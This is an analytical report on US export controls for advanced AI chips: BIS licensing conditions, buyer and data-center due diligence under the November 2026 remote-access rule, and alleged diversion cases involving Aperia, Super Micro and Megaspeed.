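The most detailed set of buyer assurances came with a decision to loosen the controls. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to send advanced chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would normally refuse them. On January 15, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS's examples are Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, and AMD's MI325X.

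The change covered only exports from the United States to end users located in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries and for Chinese companies' units abroad. A Shenzhen group might therefore be approved to receive H200s at home, but its subsidiary in Singapore would probably be refused.

Applicants had to show that the exports would not divert factory capacity from American customers or delay their orders. The total computing power of a chip model sent to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the applicant had shipped for use in the United States. The other conditions concerned the buyer.

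Because BIS was allowing the chips into China, it restricted particular uses and users rather than Chinese companies in general. The applicant had to confirm that the chips were not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. It also had to confirm that no party on the Entity List, no party under certain sanctions, and no military or military-intelligence end user would get remote access. Anyone can look up the Entity List, but identifying a military end user is harder, because BIS's definition also includes organisations whose work supports military uses.

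### Know-your-customer procedures and remote users

Suppose Nvidia applies to send 1,000 H200 chips to a cloud provider in Shanghai that plans to rent them out. The provider is the "ultimate consignee", the party abroad that finally receives the goods.

Nvidia must obtain a description of the provider's know-your-customer procedures for keeping out the forbidden users, and send it to BIS. BIS wrote in the preamble, the explanation that precedes the legal text, that the buyer would employ "rigorous" procedures. The binding text requires only a description and sets no standard for what the procedures must contain. The 2024 proposal had specified what an American cloud provider would have to collect from its foreign customers. BIS could still reject a vague description, since it was deciding case by case. But an applicant could not tell from the text how thorough its buyer's checks had to be,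 and a buyer could describe excellent procedures and then not follow them.

Nvidia must also list the provider's intended remote users from eight places: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. This covers users who are located there or whose headquarters or ultimate parents are, so a Shanghai provider would probably have to name most of its customers. A company from Zimbabwe would not have to be listed, although Zimbabwe is among the larger group of embargoed countries. BIS and the other reviewing agencies can use the list to see who expects to use the chips, but being on it does not disqualify a user.

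The list covers "intended" users, and the condition does not require updating it when the provider signs up new customers. How the list applies to resellers is also unclear. If the provider rents 200 of the chips to a reseller in Singapore, the reseller's Chinese customers are the remote users in the ordinary sense, but the provider may not know their names. Under the rule, the applicant must get the information from the provider or from another party to the transaction that has it. The reseller could be that other party, but only if it counts as a party to the chip sale.

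Because the Shanghai company rents out computing power, Nvidia, as the license applicant, has a further duty. Under the rule, the applicant "verifies" that the provider, or any cloud customer using the chips, meets the conditions on forbidden users. The applicant also verifies that they will not pass the weights of models trained on the chips to any end user not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS permits it. The provider and its customers must not give a forbidden party remote access, even indirectly, to an algorithm trained on the chips.

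These last conditions extend the assurance well beyond the rental of chips. If a customer trains a chatbot on the H200s and offers it to the public, Nvidia's assurance would hold only if the customer prevented people at, for example, a Chinese military research institute from opening accounts. Nvidia may have no contract with that customer. Many Chinese companies also publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which would seem to pass the weights to users that nobody has disclosed. BIS had expressly exempted intentional publication from the conditions for vetted data centers in the AI Diffusion Rule, but it included no such exemption here.

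### Who tested the answers

The rule allows the applicant to verify these points "through the ultimate consignee, if necessary". Nvidia could ask the Shanghai provider whether the provider and its customers were complying, and pass on the answer. In practice, the duty to verify is close to a duty to ask, because the company being checked can supply the evidence about itself. Two of the three points are also promises about future conduct, which an applicant cannot check in advance.

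BIS did require independent testing, but only of the chips. Before any shipment, an American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale had to confirm, in the United States, that the chips' performance matched the application. The laboratory could choose and test a sample from each batch. It did not check the buyer's building, customer records or know-your-customer procedures. The independent check therefore covered the facts Nvidia already knew best, and Nvidia could rely on the buyer for information about the users.

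That left BIS as the only outside party checking the buyer's answers. It said it would "routinely confirm" the accuracy of "relevant elements" of the certifications by any method it found appropriate, but did not specify which elements were relevant. It could compare the names of remote users with the Entity List or intelligence reports, but inspecting a data center in Shanghai would require the Chinese government's consent.

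BIS's paperwork estimates suggest that it did not expect applicants to do much more work. It predicted 100 more license applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work in total, or about 17 minutes per application. Such estimates count the time spent completing official forms and may not include the investigation behind them, but in 2024 BIS estimated 20 minutes for identifying and verifying a single cloud customer.

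The timing of the certification further weakened the checks. An applicant qualified for case-by-case review if it submitted the certification or promised to submit it before export, so BIS could begin its review, and perhaps finish it, before reading how the buyer screened its customers.

### If the buyer's answers were false

A false answer from the Shanghai provider would expose Nvidia to more legal risk than a false promise under the May 2025 guidance, because Nvidia would have made its own statement to the government. The rule requires the applicant to confirm, without a qualification such as "to the best of its knowledge", that no forbidden party will get remote access. Under BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, the certifications in license application forms become part of the regulations.

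It is less clear how BIS would treat an honest applicant. The general permission to rely on a customer's statements does not apply where the regulations expressly require an inquiry, as they do here. An applicant that never asked about remote users could not cite the buyer's silence as a defense. But an applicant that asked the provider the required questions and collected a believable description and a list of users could argue that it had done everything the text required. BIS would have a stronger case if a red flag had been visible, such as a provider listing five users for 1,000 chips and refusing to say who else would rent them.

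The provider would be the more obvious target. The export regulations forbid making false statements to BIS through another person, so the provider would still be at fault if it lied only to Nvidia. BIS could refuse it further licenses, add it to the Entity List and seek penalties, but would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

The rule lets BIS disqualify a testing laboratory at any time and for any reason, but has no equivalent provision for a buyer whose customer checks fail. BIS could revoke a license under its general powers, which would stop chips that had not yet left the United States. Chips already in Shanghai would remain there, and the provider could keep renting them to the user it had concealed.

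## False and disputed end users: Singapore, Super Micro and Megaspeed

Prosecutors allege that some server buyers gave suppliers false answers. Singapore has charged five people and six companies over such sales, and the United States has charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro. Another buyer, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, is on the Entity List, but no court has ruled on its conduct. All three disputes are mainly about where the chips went, and secondarily about who used them.

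### Aperia Group's end-user forms

Aperia Group, three related companies in Singapore, bought servers from Dell, Super Micro and Asus. Prosecutors allege that its executives falsely told these suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user. CNA's *Tech firm CEO charged with laundering S$38 million in bungalow purchase* reports that the alleged false statement was in an end-use and end-user certification form, which suppliers usually require because they have a duty to ask who the end user is. CNA's *S$55 million Good Class Bungalow seized in connection with Nvidia chip movement* (2026) reports that the police date the statements to between November 2023 and February 2025. The accused are the chief executive, Alan Wei Zhaolun, the finance chief, Jenny Lim, and the head of sales, Aaron Woon.

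Aperia International allegedly resold many of the servers. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that two other companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, acquired 917 of them, worth more than US$100 million in total, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. In November 2026 prosecutors charged both companies and Shi Bingjie, who held senior posts at both. The prosecutors allege that the buyers had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of fraud.

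Li Ming, a Chinese national, is separately accused of telling Super Micro that a company he controlled, Luxuriate Your Life, would hold the servers it was buying and lease them to others. CNA reports that his case involves about US$140 million. Even if such a statement is true, it does not identify who will use the servers.

The case began with an anonymous tip. Singapore's home affairs minister said in March 2025 that the tip had not come from any country, according to HeadTopics' *Singapore charges fifth person in Nvidia chips fraud case*. In February, police and customs officers had raided the companies and arrested nine people. The servers went to Malaysia, but the minister said it was unclear whether they stayed there, according to Reuters' *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. The authorities have said only that the servers may contain Nvidia chips.

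Singapore chose to prosecute a fraud on the suppliers, so its case centres on what the buyers told them and does not require proof that chips reached China. News reports of the charges do not describe what the suppliers did to check the forms. In November 2026 the Home Affairs Ministry complained that Super Micro had cooperated only to a limited extent with its investigation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* (2026). Super Micro said it had been responsive.

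Wei denies the charges, which his lawyers called "misconceived". They said he and the three companies would contest all of them, and asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*. US rules changed repeatedly in those years, which might explain confusion about whether a sale needed a license. The changes seem less likely to explain a wrong answer about whether Aperia would keep the servers. As of December 2026 no court has decided the matter, and Shi and his two companies are due back in court on January 4, 2027.

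If the allegations are true, the duty to ask produced signed forms that gave the suppliers a defense and prosecutors a false statement to charge, but it did not stop the servers from going to other companies. A duty to verify would probably have caught this if the supplier had visited some weeks after delivery, because 917 machines had allegedly gone to other companies within about nine months. A visit before the sale would have been less useful, because a dishonest buyer can show the same empty data hall as an honest one.

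### Dummy servers for the Super Micro auditors

US prosecutors say that Super Micro carried out visits and that the people behind the scheme prepared for them. In March 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, director and senior vice president of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker.

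Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers in the company's own name. Super Micro often assembled the machines in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. That figure covers all of its purchases, though news reports often treat it as the value of the smuggled goods. Prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

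Company-1's executives and the defendants allegedly gave Super Micro's own compliance team papers that falsely showed Company-1 as the end user, so that the team would approve the sales. As the orders grew, the team put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonpro Archive's summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases, which suggested that Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying.

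Prosecutors say the defendants filled a rented warehouse with dummy servers, non-working replicas of machines already in China, for an audit in August 2025. They allegedly reused some of the replicas when the Commerce Department sent an inspector in December 2025. Before that visit, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to peel off labels and serial number stickers and attach them to the replicas and boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. Prosecutors have published the images, but their announcement does not explain what first led them to Company-1.

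These checks went well beyond a duty to ask. Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the growth in orders, stopped deliveries, looked for evidence that there was space for the servers and arranged inspections, which is close to what BIS recommended in May 2025. On the prosecutors' account, the checks failed because people who wanted the sales could influence who inspected the warehouse and what the inspectors saw. An auditor chosen without the sales staff would have helped. Because a sticker can be put on any box, it would also have helped to use a test that a replica cannot pass, such as switching on a random sample of servers and reading the chips' identifiers.

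Super Micro says the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it has cooperated with the government, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). Nvidia told AP that it does not service diverted systems and that enforcement is "rigorous and effective". In August 2026 Super Micro published the results of an independent review, described in Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation*. The review found no evidence that any current member of senior management had known of the alleged scheme. This finding does not cover Liaw, who was a senior vice president and board member during the sales. Super Micro dismissed several people in sales, technical support and business development, but nobody in compliance.

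Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, but it remains exposed under the export rules because BIS can attribute employees' knowledge to their company. BIS may therefore treat Super Micro as having known, even if two managers deceived it.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. He admitted his own part, but his plea does not prove the case against Liaw or Chang. Liaw denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Mint still described the allegations as unproven in mid-November. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges.

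In a related case, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up server exports to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quotes the news site Ars Technica, reports that the nine include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees. If that is right, a supplier further up the chain had the same weakness.

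### Megaspeed and the missing inventory

With Megaspeed, it is much less clear who told whom what. The company presents itself as an Nvidia cloud partner. It imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates from its founding in 2023 to November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Daily Sabah's *What to know about Megaspeed, blacklisted tech firm with opaque ties* reports that the United States is investigating allegations that the company bought chips on the pretext of equipping data centers in Southeast Asia and sent them to Chinese customers. Neither government has published a specific form or email that it says was false.

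The US inquiry began in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the request prompted Nvidia's decision. BIS added Megaspeed and six related firms to the Entity List 17 months later, on November 23, 2026. Until then, Nvidia's refusal did not legally stop other suppliers from selling to Megaspeed.

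Earlier in 2026, Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request and found no chips, only server racks that appeared never to have been unpacked. An unnamed Indonesian official told The Straits Times that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it had then gone to China, possibly by private jet (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026). Nobody has publicly confirmed the official's account.

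Reporters from the news agency AFP found Megaspeed's Singapore office locked with nobody inside, and neighbours told them they had seen no one there for months, according to Daily Sabah. Megaspeed (Thailand)'s registered address in Bangkok was a shared workspace, where its office had two desks. These details resemble BIS's red flags for buyers with virtual offices. They are weak evidence by themselves, since a cloud provider that leases space in other firms' data centers needs few desks. Malaysia's trade ministry says Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, leases space in this way.

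Ownership is disputed too. MSFusion, another of the listed companies, shares a director with Megaspeed but belongs to a Cayman Islands holding company and denies any "equity relationship" with Megaspeed. A supplier that had asked MSFusion only for its shareholders might have received a true answer that did not mention Megaspeed.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said on November 12 that it had hired a US law firm to review its compliance and make a full inventory of its chips. Nvidia has said that it recently formed a committee to oversee export compliance. The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal* reports this and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asking, "Did Nvidia know their client"? The new committee does not show whether Nvidia knew its client when it made sales before June 2025.

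BIS justified the listing by citing a "significant risk" that the companies could divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. This judgment about risk requires less proof than a criminal charge and does not establish that Megaspeed diverted anything. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that the listing omits the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods that contain US technology. BIS rejects his reading and says any export of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful. The US and Singaporean investigations continue, and Malaysia has advised its data centers not to serve the listed firms.

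The duty that would have caught Megaspeed depends on what it did. If the chips went to China, a supplier could have limited the loss by counting them after each delivery and refusing to send more until the numbers matched. The inventory the company has promised is the same check, but it comes years late. If the chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese customers rented them, a count would have found nothing wrong.

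### Renting openly from China

Many Chinese companies rented computing power abroad and had no need to hide it. Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, signed a US$150 million contract with a Southeast Asian cloud provider for a cluster of Nvidia B300 chips in Indonesia. The B300 is a Blackwell chip, one generation newer than the H200, and suppliers may not sell it to China without a license. According to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026), Moonshot agreed to pay about half the price in advance, compared with the typical 15 percent. It abandoned the deal after the November 2026 rule.

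Such contracts were common. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Tencent has a deal to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asian data centers from the American company Oracle, and that ByteDance and Alibaba are pursuing similar leases. Neither report describes a false statement to a supplier or a provider. Before November 2026, most of the industry understood the law to allow ordinary commercial rentals of this kind, although BIS later argued that its 2023 wording had covered them.

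No duty to notify, ask or verify would have stopped these rentals, because the provider already knew that Moonshot was Chinese and that fact made no legal difference. Customer checks can enforce a limit on who may rent only if such a limit exists.

### Chips that outsiders found

In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300 chips by reading the output of DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia program that data center operators use to monitor the health of their chips. Some operators leave this output open to the internet without a password. It includes each chip's model and unique identifier, which were missing from the labels on Super Micro's replicas. The network addresses pointed to China, and The Information, a technology news site, tied them to the state-owned carrier China Telecom.

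Lava itself did not name the carrier. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports Lava's warnings that a relay could make hardware elsewhere appear to be in China, and that its finding did not establish any breach of export controls. The 32 chips were among 4,724 Nvidia chips at addresses that appeared to be Chinese, of which 374 were Blackwell models. Nobody knows how the chips got there, so it is not yet possible to say which seller should have made which checks.

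A month later Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware in Shanghai through loan papers. A local company had offered a rack of 72 chips as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan and had given the lender its serial number. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell chips found at China data centre linked to Alice Huang* (2026), whose title refers to a former Megaspeed director, reports that journalists entered the number in a public warranty database, which identified the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought the rack from it. GSMinfo's Ukrainian summary, *У Китаї знайшли заборонені сервери NVIDIA Blackwell, попри експортні обмеження США*, adds that a single unnamed Bloomberg source traced some of the servers to an original sale to Aperia Cloud Services, one of the companies charged in Singapore. A government that can demand Gigabyte's sales records could check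 this claim quickly. If suppliers had to record buyers' names with serial numbers, such tracing would be routine.

Nvidia did not deny Lava's findings. It called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and put diversion in recent court cases at "less than one half of one percent", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That percentage covers only diversion that prosecutors have found and charged, so it is a poor guide to the total. Lava's findings can't be used to estimate the total either, because nobody knows what share of Chinese data centers leave their monitoring open, and some of the chips may be outside China. US officials believe the trade is worth billions of dollars. The markup would pay for many false leases, since a B300 rack that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China.

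The detected cases are also not representative of all the ways to deceive a seller. An anonymous tip, an open monitoring port and a serial number in a loan file all exposed hardware that had moved, or seemed to have moved, to the wrong place. If a customer lies about its parent company and rents servers in a genuine data center, the servers don't move, so none of these clues would appear.

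## The November 2026 rule: what chip suppliers must say and find out

On November 19, 2026, BIS added § 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations. Under this rule, the legality of a chip sale can depend on who will rent the chips afterwards. A supplier must therefore learn something about its buyer's customers as well as its buyer, and must check for customers who rent servers in a genuine data center without ever moving them.

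In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule would prevent companies from getting around the limits on chip shipments by renting computing power in third countries, and that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. According to a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the remark about who directed and wrote the rule points to a split within the government over whether to issue it.

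### When a supplier needs a license

A supplier needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they are going to a data center abroad that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP). BIS reviews applications case by case, and none of the usual license exceptions apply. Shipments already on their way on November 19 may continue under the old rules if they are completed within 30 days.

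National Law Review points out that the requirement does not cover data centers in the United States, because chips that stay in the country have not been exported. A Shenzhen company could rent 800 H100s in Texas without triggering § 744.24.

In other respects the requirement is broad. It depends on what the data center does with its capacity, and apparently not on how it will use the servers being sold. Suppose the Taiwanese server company from the earlier example knows that the Japanese operator already rents 800 H100s to a company in Shenzhen. On the rule's wording, the server company would need a license to sell that operator even one more server, including one meant for a German customer.

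The type of use rarely matters either. Unlike the promise BIS suggested to cloud providers in May 2025, the new limit also covers chips that run finished models, so a Chinese company operating a chatbot on 800 rented H100s is over the limit.

Suppliers can also no longer always rely on the "de minimis" allowance, under which US export rules often disregard a foreign-made product, such as a server, if controlled American parts account for only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster explains that companies cannot use this allowance if they know that anyone in the supply chain intends the restricted use.

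### The limit in chips

BIS did not say how much hardware the limit represents, but National Law Review worked it out:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 chips |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | about 54,000 | 223 chips |
| Rack of 72 B200s | about 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
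| Rack of 72 B300s | about 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

For H100s, the limit is 95 ordinary eight-chip servers. WilmerHale calls this notably low and compares it with the AI Diffusion Rule's small-order exception, which would have allowed more than twice as much. But that exception limited how much a buyer could receive in a year, whoever its customers were. The new limit counts only what restricted companies can use, so a data center with no such customers, direct or indirect, can buy 100,000 H100s without a license under § 744.24.

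BIS describes the limit as a level of computing power at which a company can train or run advanced models. For 16-bit numbers, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. A cluster of that size would need more than four years at its peak rate to perform 10^26 operations, the provisional threshold for reporting large training runs in President Biden's order 14110. A company can train a useful model with far fewer operations, and can serve many users with 758 H100s, but the limit is well below the cluster size needed for the largest training runs.

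TPP measures a rate of calculation, and the limit does not depend on how long the chips are rented. On its face, renting 750 H100s for a year stays under the limit, while renting 800 for a week exceeds it.

BIS also appears to add up the computing power that all restricted companies use in a data center. If three Chinese customers each rent 300 H100s, the total is 900 and the data center is over the limit, although no single customer is. A supplier that knows about only one of them cannot tell whether it needs a license.

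Capacity at several sites counts together if the sites are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator cannot stay under the limit by renting out 400 H100s in Osaka and 400 in Tokyo if the two sites are linked in this way. A server seller would rarely know whether they are, because that depends on how the operator's software distributes jobs.

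A supplier can also need a license when the total is below 12,000,000 TPP. In the rule's preamble, BIS interprets its 2023 license requirement as covering chips for a data center where a restricted company is the main remote user, with more than 50 percent of the computing power. Holland & Knight quotes this passage, which sets no minimum size. If a Shenzhen company rented 250 of the 400 H100s in a small hall, it would use 3,958,000 TPP, a third of the new limit but 62.5 percent of the hall's computing power. Under BIS's reading, a supplier that knew this would need a license.

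### What the supplier must tell the buyer

A supplier that ships without a license must give the recipient a notice. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) traces this duty to § 744.24(e). According to Jones Day, the supplier must state in the notice that a license will be necessary if the recipient uses the items to give restricted companies more than 12,000,000 TPP, and that whoever uses or transfers the items for that purpose must get the license from BIS. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the supplier must tell the recipient to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance.

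This is a duty to notify, and complying costs very little. The Taiwanese server company could probably do so with a standard paragraph in its sales documents.

The notice is useful because data centers take on new customers after the servers arrive. BIS treats a later change to the restricted use as an in-country transfer, for which the operator can be liable. An operator that has received the notice can hardly claim that it did not know US law applied to its rentals. The notice has less effect on an operator that ignores it, and the supplier does not have to check whether the operator has read it.

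A supplier with repeat customers has more to do, because what it knows matters at each sale. If the Japanese operator signed a large Chinese customer in March and orders more servers in June, the supplier's inquiries from the previous year will be out of date. National Law Review advises suppliers to consider whether their procedures would detect such changes after delivery.

### What the supplier must find out

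The larger burden comes from Note 3 to the license requirement in § 744.24(a)(1), which concerns how a supplier shows that it did not know of the restricted use. BIS expects the supplier to get information from the foreign data center about its know-your-customer checks and to be able to produce that information. Those checks must cover whether people or companies in China, Macau or another embargoed country directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers.

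Sending the notice does not by itself satisfy Note 3. Suppose the Japanese operator tells a salesman that a Shenzhen company will rent all 800 chips, and the server company ships them without a license but with a notice that such a rental requires one. The server company has broken the law, because it knew of the restricted use and needed a license itself. The notice is for shipments made without a license, which are allowed only if the supplier lacks this knowledge, so the supplier has to find out about the data center's customers before sending it.

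Note 3 is harder to classify than the notice because it requires suppliers to do more than ask but does not impose a full duty to verify. Holland & Knight describes it as an affirmative obligation to obtain the information, while Jones Day writes that suppliers must ask about the data center's customers. A supplier that only collected a signed form would be taking a risk, because the information must be "sufficient to verify compliance". But the data center checks its own customers, and the supplier has to see the results but does not have to repeat the checks.

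The main practical question will probably be how much information is enough. A description of the operator's procedures would not show what the operator learned about its customers. A complete customer list would reveal much more, but many operators have promised their customers confidentiality, and a server maker that also rents out computing power may compete with the operator. A workable compromise might be a signed statement of how much computing power the operator rents to restricted companies, with the ultimate parent of each large customer and the evidence for it. That would answer the question on which the license depends, though BIS could still decide that it wanted more.

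Even a careful supplier can miss restricted companies that rent through a reseller. Suppose the Japanese operator rents 760 of its H100s to the reseller in Singapore. The operator's ownership check finds nothing wrong because the reseller's owners are all Singaporean. But the reseller may be renting all of the chips to companies in Shenzhen, and the license requirement covers this kind of indirect access. National Law Review describes the supplier's inquiry as two layers deep, covering its customer and its customer's customers. In this example, the restricted companies are in the third layer.

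The supplier is liable only if it has knowledge, but awareness of a high probability is enough. A supplier that learned that one reseller had taken almost the whole hall would therefore have good reason to ask who the reseller's customers were. To catch an unrestricted customer that trains models for a restricted company, the data center would have to ask who owns its customers and who their clients are.

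### When the data center does not answer

Under Note 3, a data center that declines or is unable to provide sufficient information raises a red flag that "presumptively" gives the supplier knowledge. A supplier that ships without resolving the flag commits a violation unless it has a license.

This is much stricter than BIS's general guidance, which let a seller rely on the buyer's statements when there was no warning sign. BIS's May 2025 list already treated a similar failure to answer as a red flag, but only as guidance. Under § 744.24, BIS can start by showing that the data center did not answer and that the supplier shipped anyway.

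An operator might refuse to say who uses its capacity because of confidentiality clauses, or it might not know because it rents the capacity wholesale and has never asked. Neither reason suggests that Chinese companies are renting there, but the supplier must stop in either case.

The supplier can rebut the presumption by resolving the red flag "before proceeding", most simply by getting a better answer from the operator. If the operator will not reveal customers' names, it might let an independent auditor examine its records and report only the ownership findings and the totals. Company registers and public announcements may help with large customers. A bare promise not to serve restricted companies would be weak evidence, because an operator that does not know who its users are cannot know whether it is keeping the promise.

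A supplier could sometimes answer the question by calculating a site's capacity. If a site will have only 400 H100s after the delivery, its total is 6,332,800 TPP, so no customer there can exceed the limit. A supplier that could document this capacity and show that there are no linked sites would have a good answer without knowing any customer's name. It would still have to consider the 50 percent test.

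If the supplier cannot resolve the flag, it can apply for a license or drop the sale. It is less clear what would happen if it shipped anyway and the data center turned out to have no restricted customers. The supplier could argue that there was no restricted use to know about, but it would be making that argument to the agency that issued the warning.

The presumption applies when a data center fails to answer, so it does much less against one that lies. People prepared to produce false leases, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, could also supply a plausible list of customers and get the chips, because the supplier would then have the information that Note 3 calls for. An honest operator could lose the sale by admitting that it does not know its resellers' customers.

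Collecting the answers still has some value. A false customer list is a specific statement, so prosecutors can bring charges over it, as Singapore's have done over end-user forms. BIS could also compare the lists that an operator gave different suppliers.

### The presumption for chip foundries

BIS had already used a presumption earlier in the supply chain. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs and may not know what a finished chip is for or who will receive it. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out extra checks for foundries and chip-packaging companies, after members of the public asked for such procedures.

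Under that rule, BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data center chips, whatever the designer says about them. A foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved the designer or if the designer qualifies as "authorized", which depends partly on where the designer is headquartered. The 2025 rule also let certain foundries and approved packaging companies attest to the characteristics of the finished chip.

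A foundry therefore faces the presumption before it has asked its customer anything, while a data center's server supplier faces one only if the data center cannot or will not answer. A foundry that cannot overcome the presumption must treat the chip as controlled and get any license the chip's destination requires, whereas BIS treats a server supplier in the same position as knowing about a forbidden use.

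The foundry rule is also easier to apply in one respect, because foundries can rely on BIS's approval of a designer. Chip suppliers have no equivalent list of approved data centers now that BIS has removed the AI Diffusion Rule's vetting program, although BIS's general program for validated end users remains. Each supplier must therefore judge each operator for itself, and two suppliers could reach different conclusions about the same operator.

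Holland & Knight notes that designers headquartered outside Taiwan and certain favoured country groups cannot qualify as authorized. This excludes Israeli companies, which will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

BIS tightened the foundry rule in November 2026. Foundries and packaging companies can no longer use two of the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in China, in other countries on certain US control lists, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. According to National Law Review, a designer's location and its parent's headquarters count separately, so a designer in Singapore with a German parent is affected. BIS also now requires a license for such chips, whatever their destination, if their designer is neither approved nor authorized. It wants to oversee companies that might use advanced factories in third countries to make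 chips they could not buy.

### Letters to individual suppliers

BIS can also require a license regardless of what a supplier knows, by telling the supplier directly in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Steptoe's *BIS Issues New Guidance Targeting Diversion Risks* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that each letter specifies the items or activities it covers, how BIS will review applications, and how to apply. Under § 744.24, BIS can impose the license requirement by letter or by amending the regulations if it sees an unacceptable risk that items will end up in the restricted data center use.

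Once the server company received a letter about the Japanese operator, it would need a license even if every customer check had found nothing wrong.

Such letters let BIS act on intelligence it does not want to publish, and they are probably faster than adding a company to the Entity List. But a letter binds only the company that receives it. If BIS wrote only to Nvidia, a distributor holding Nvidia servers might keep selling to the same operator in good faith.

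BIS also has a milder option, which Steptoe calls a "red flag" letter. In it, BIS warns a supplier that a customer may have illegally passed on the same type of item before. The supplier does not automatically need a license, but it must investigate further and resolve the concern before filling another order.

### The exception for recommender systems

A supplier does not need a license under § 744.24 if the data center provides the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", a tool that ranks, filters or suggests products, services or content, like those used by online shops and social media companies. BIS made the exception because it does not think such systems pose the same threat to national security.

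The system must be designed and used exclusively for this purpose, and WilmerHale notes that the definition excludes anything designed or used to generate new content. The supplier must also report the arrangement to BIS online. BIS has published reporting instructions on its website and warns that they may change.

To rely on the exception, a supplier needs to know who will use the chips and what for. An online retailer in Shenzhen could use the same 800 H100s to rank products during the day and train a language model at night, and the supplier would see no difference. The operator might notice a change in how the chips were working, but it would normally need the customer's cooperation to be sure what jobs were running. The report to BIS therefore depends heavily on what the customer tells the operator and what the operator tells the supplier.

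### Licenses for five countries

BIS added a simpler control for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Suppliers need a license to send advanced chips or servers to these countries, or to transfer them within one, regardless of the user, the number of chips or what the supplier knows. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Holland & Knight also reports a license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved companies.

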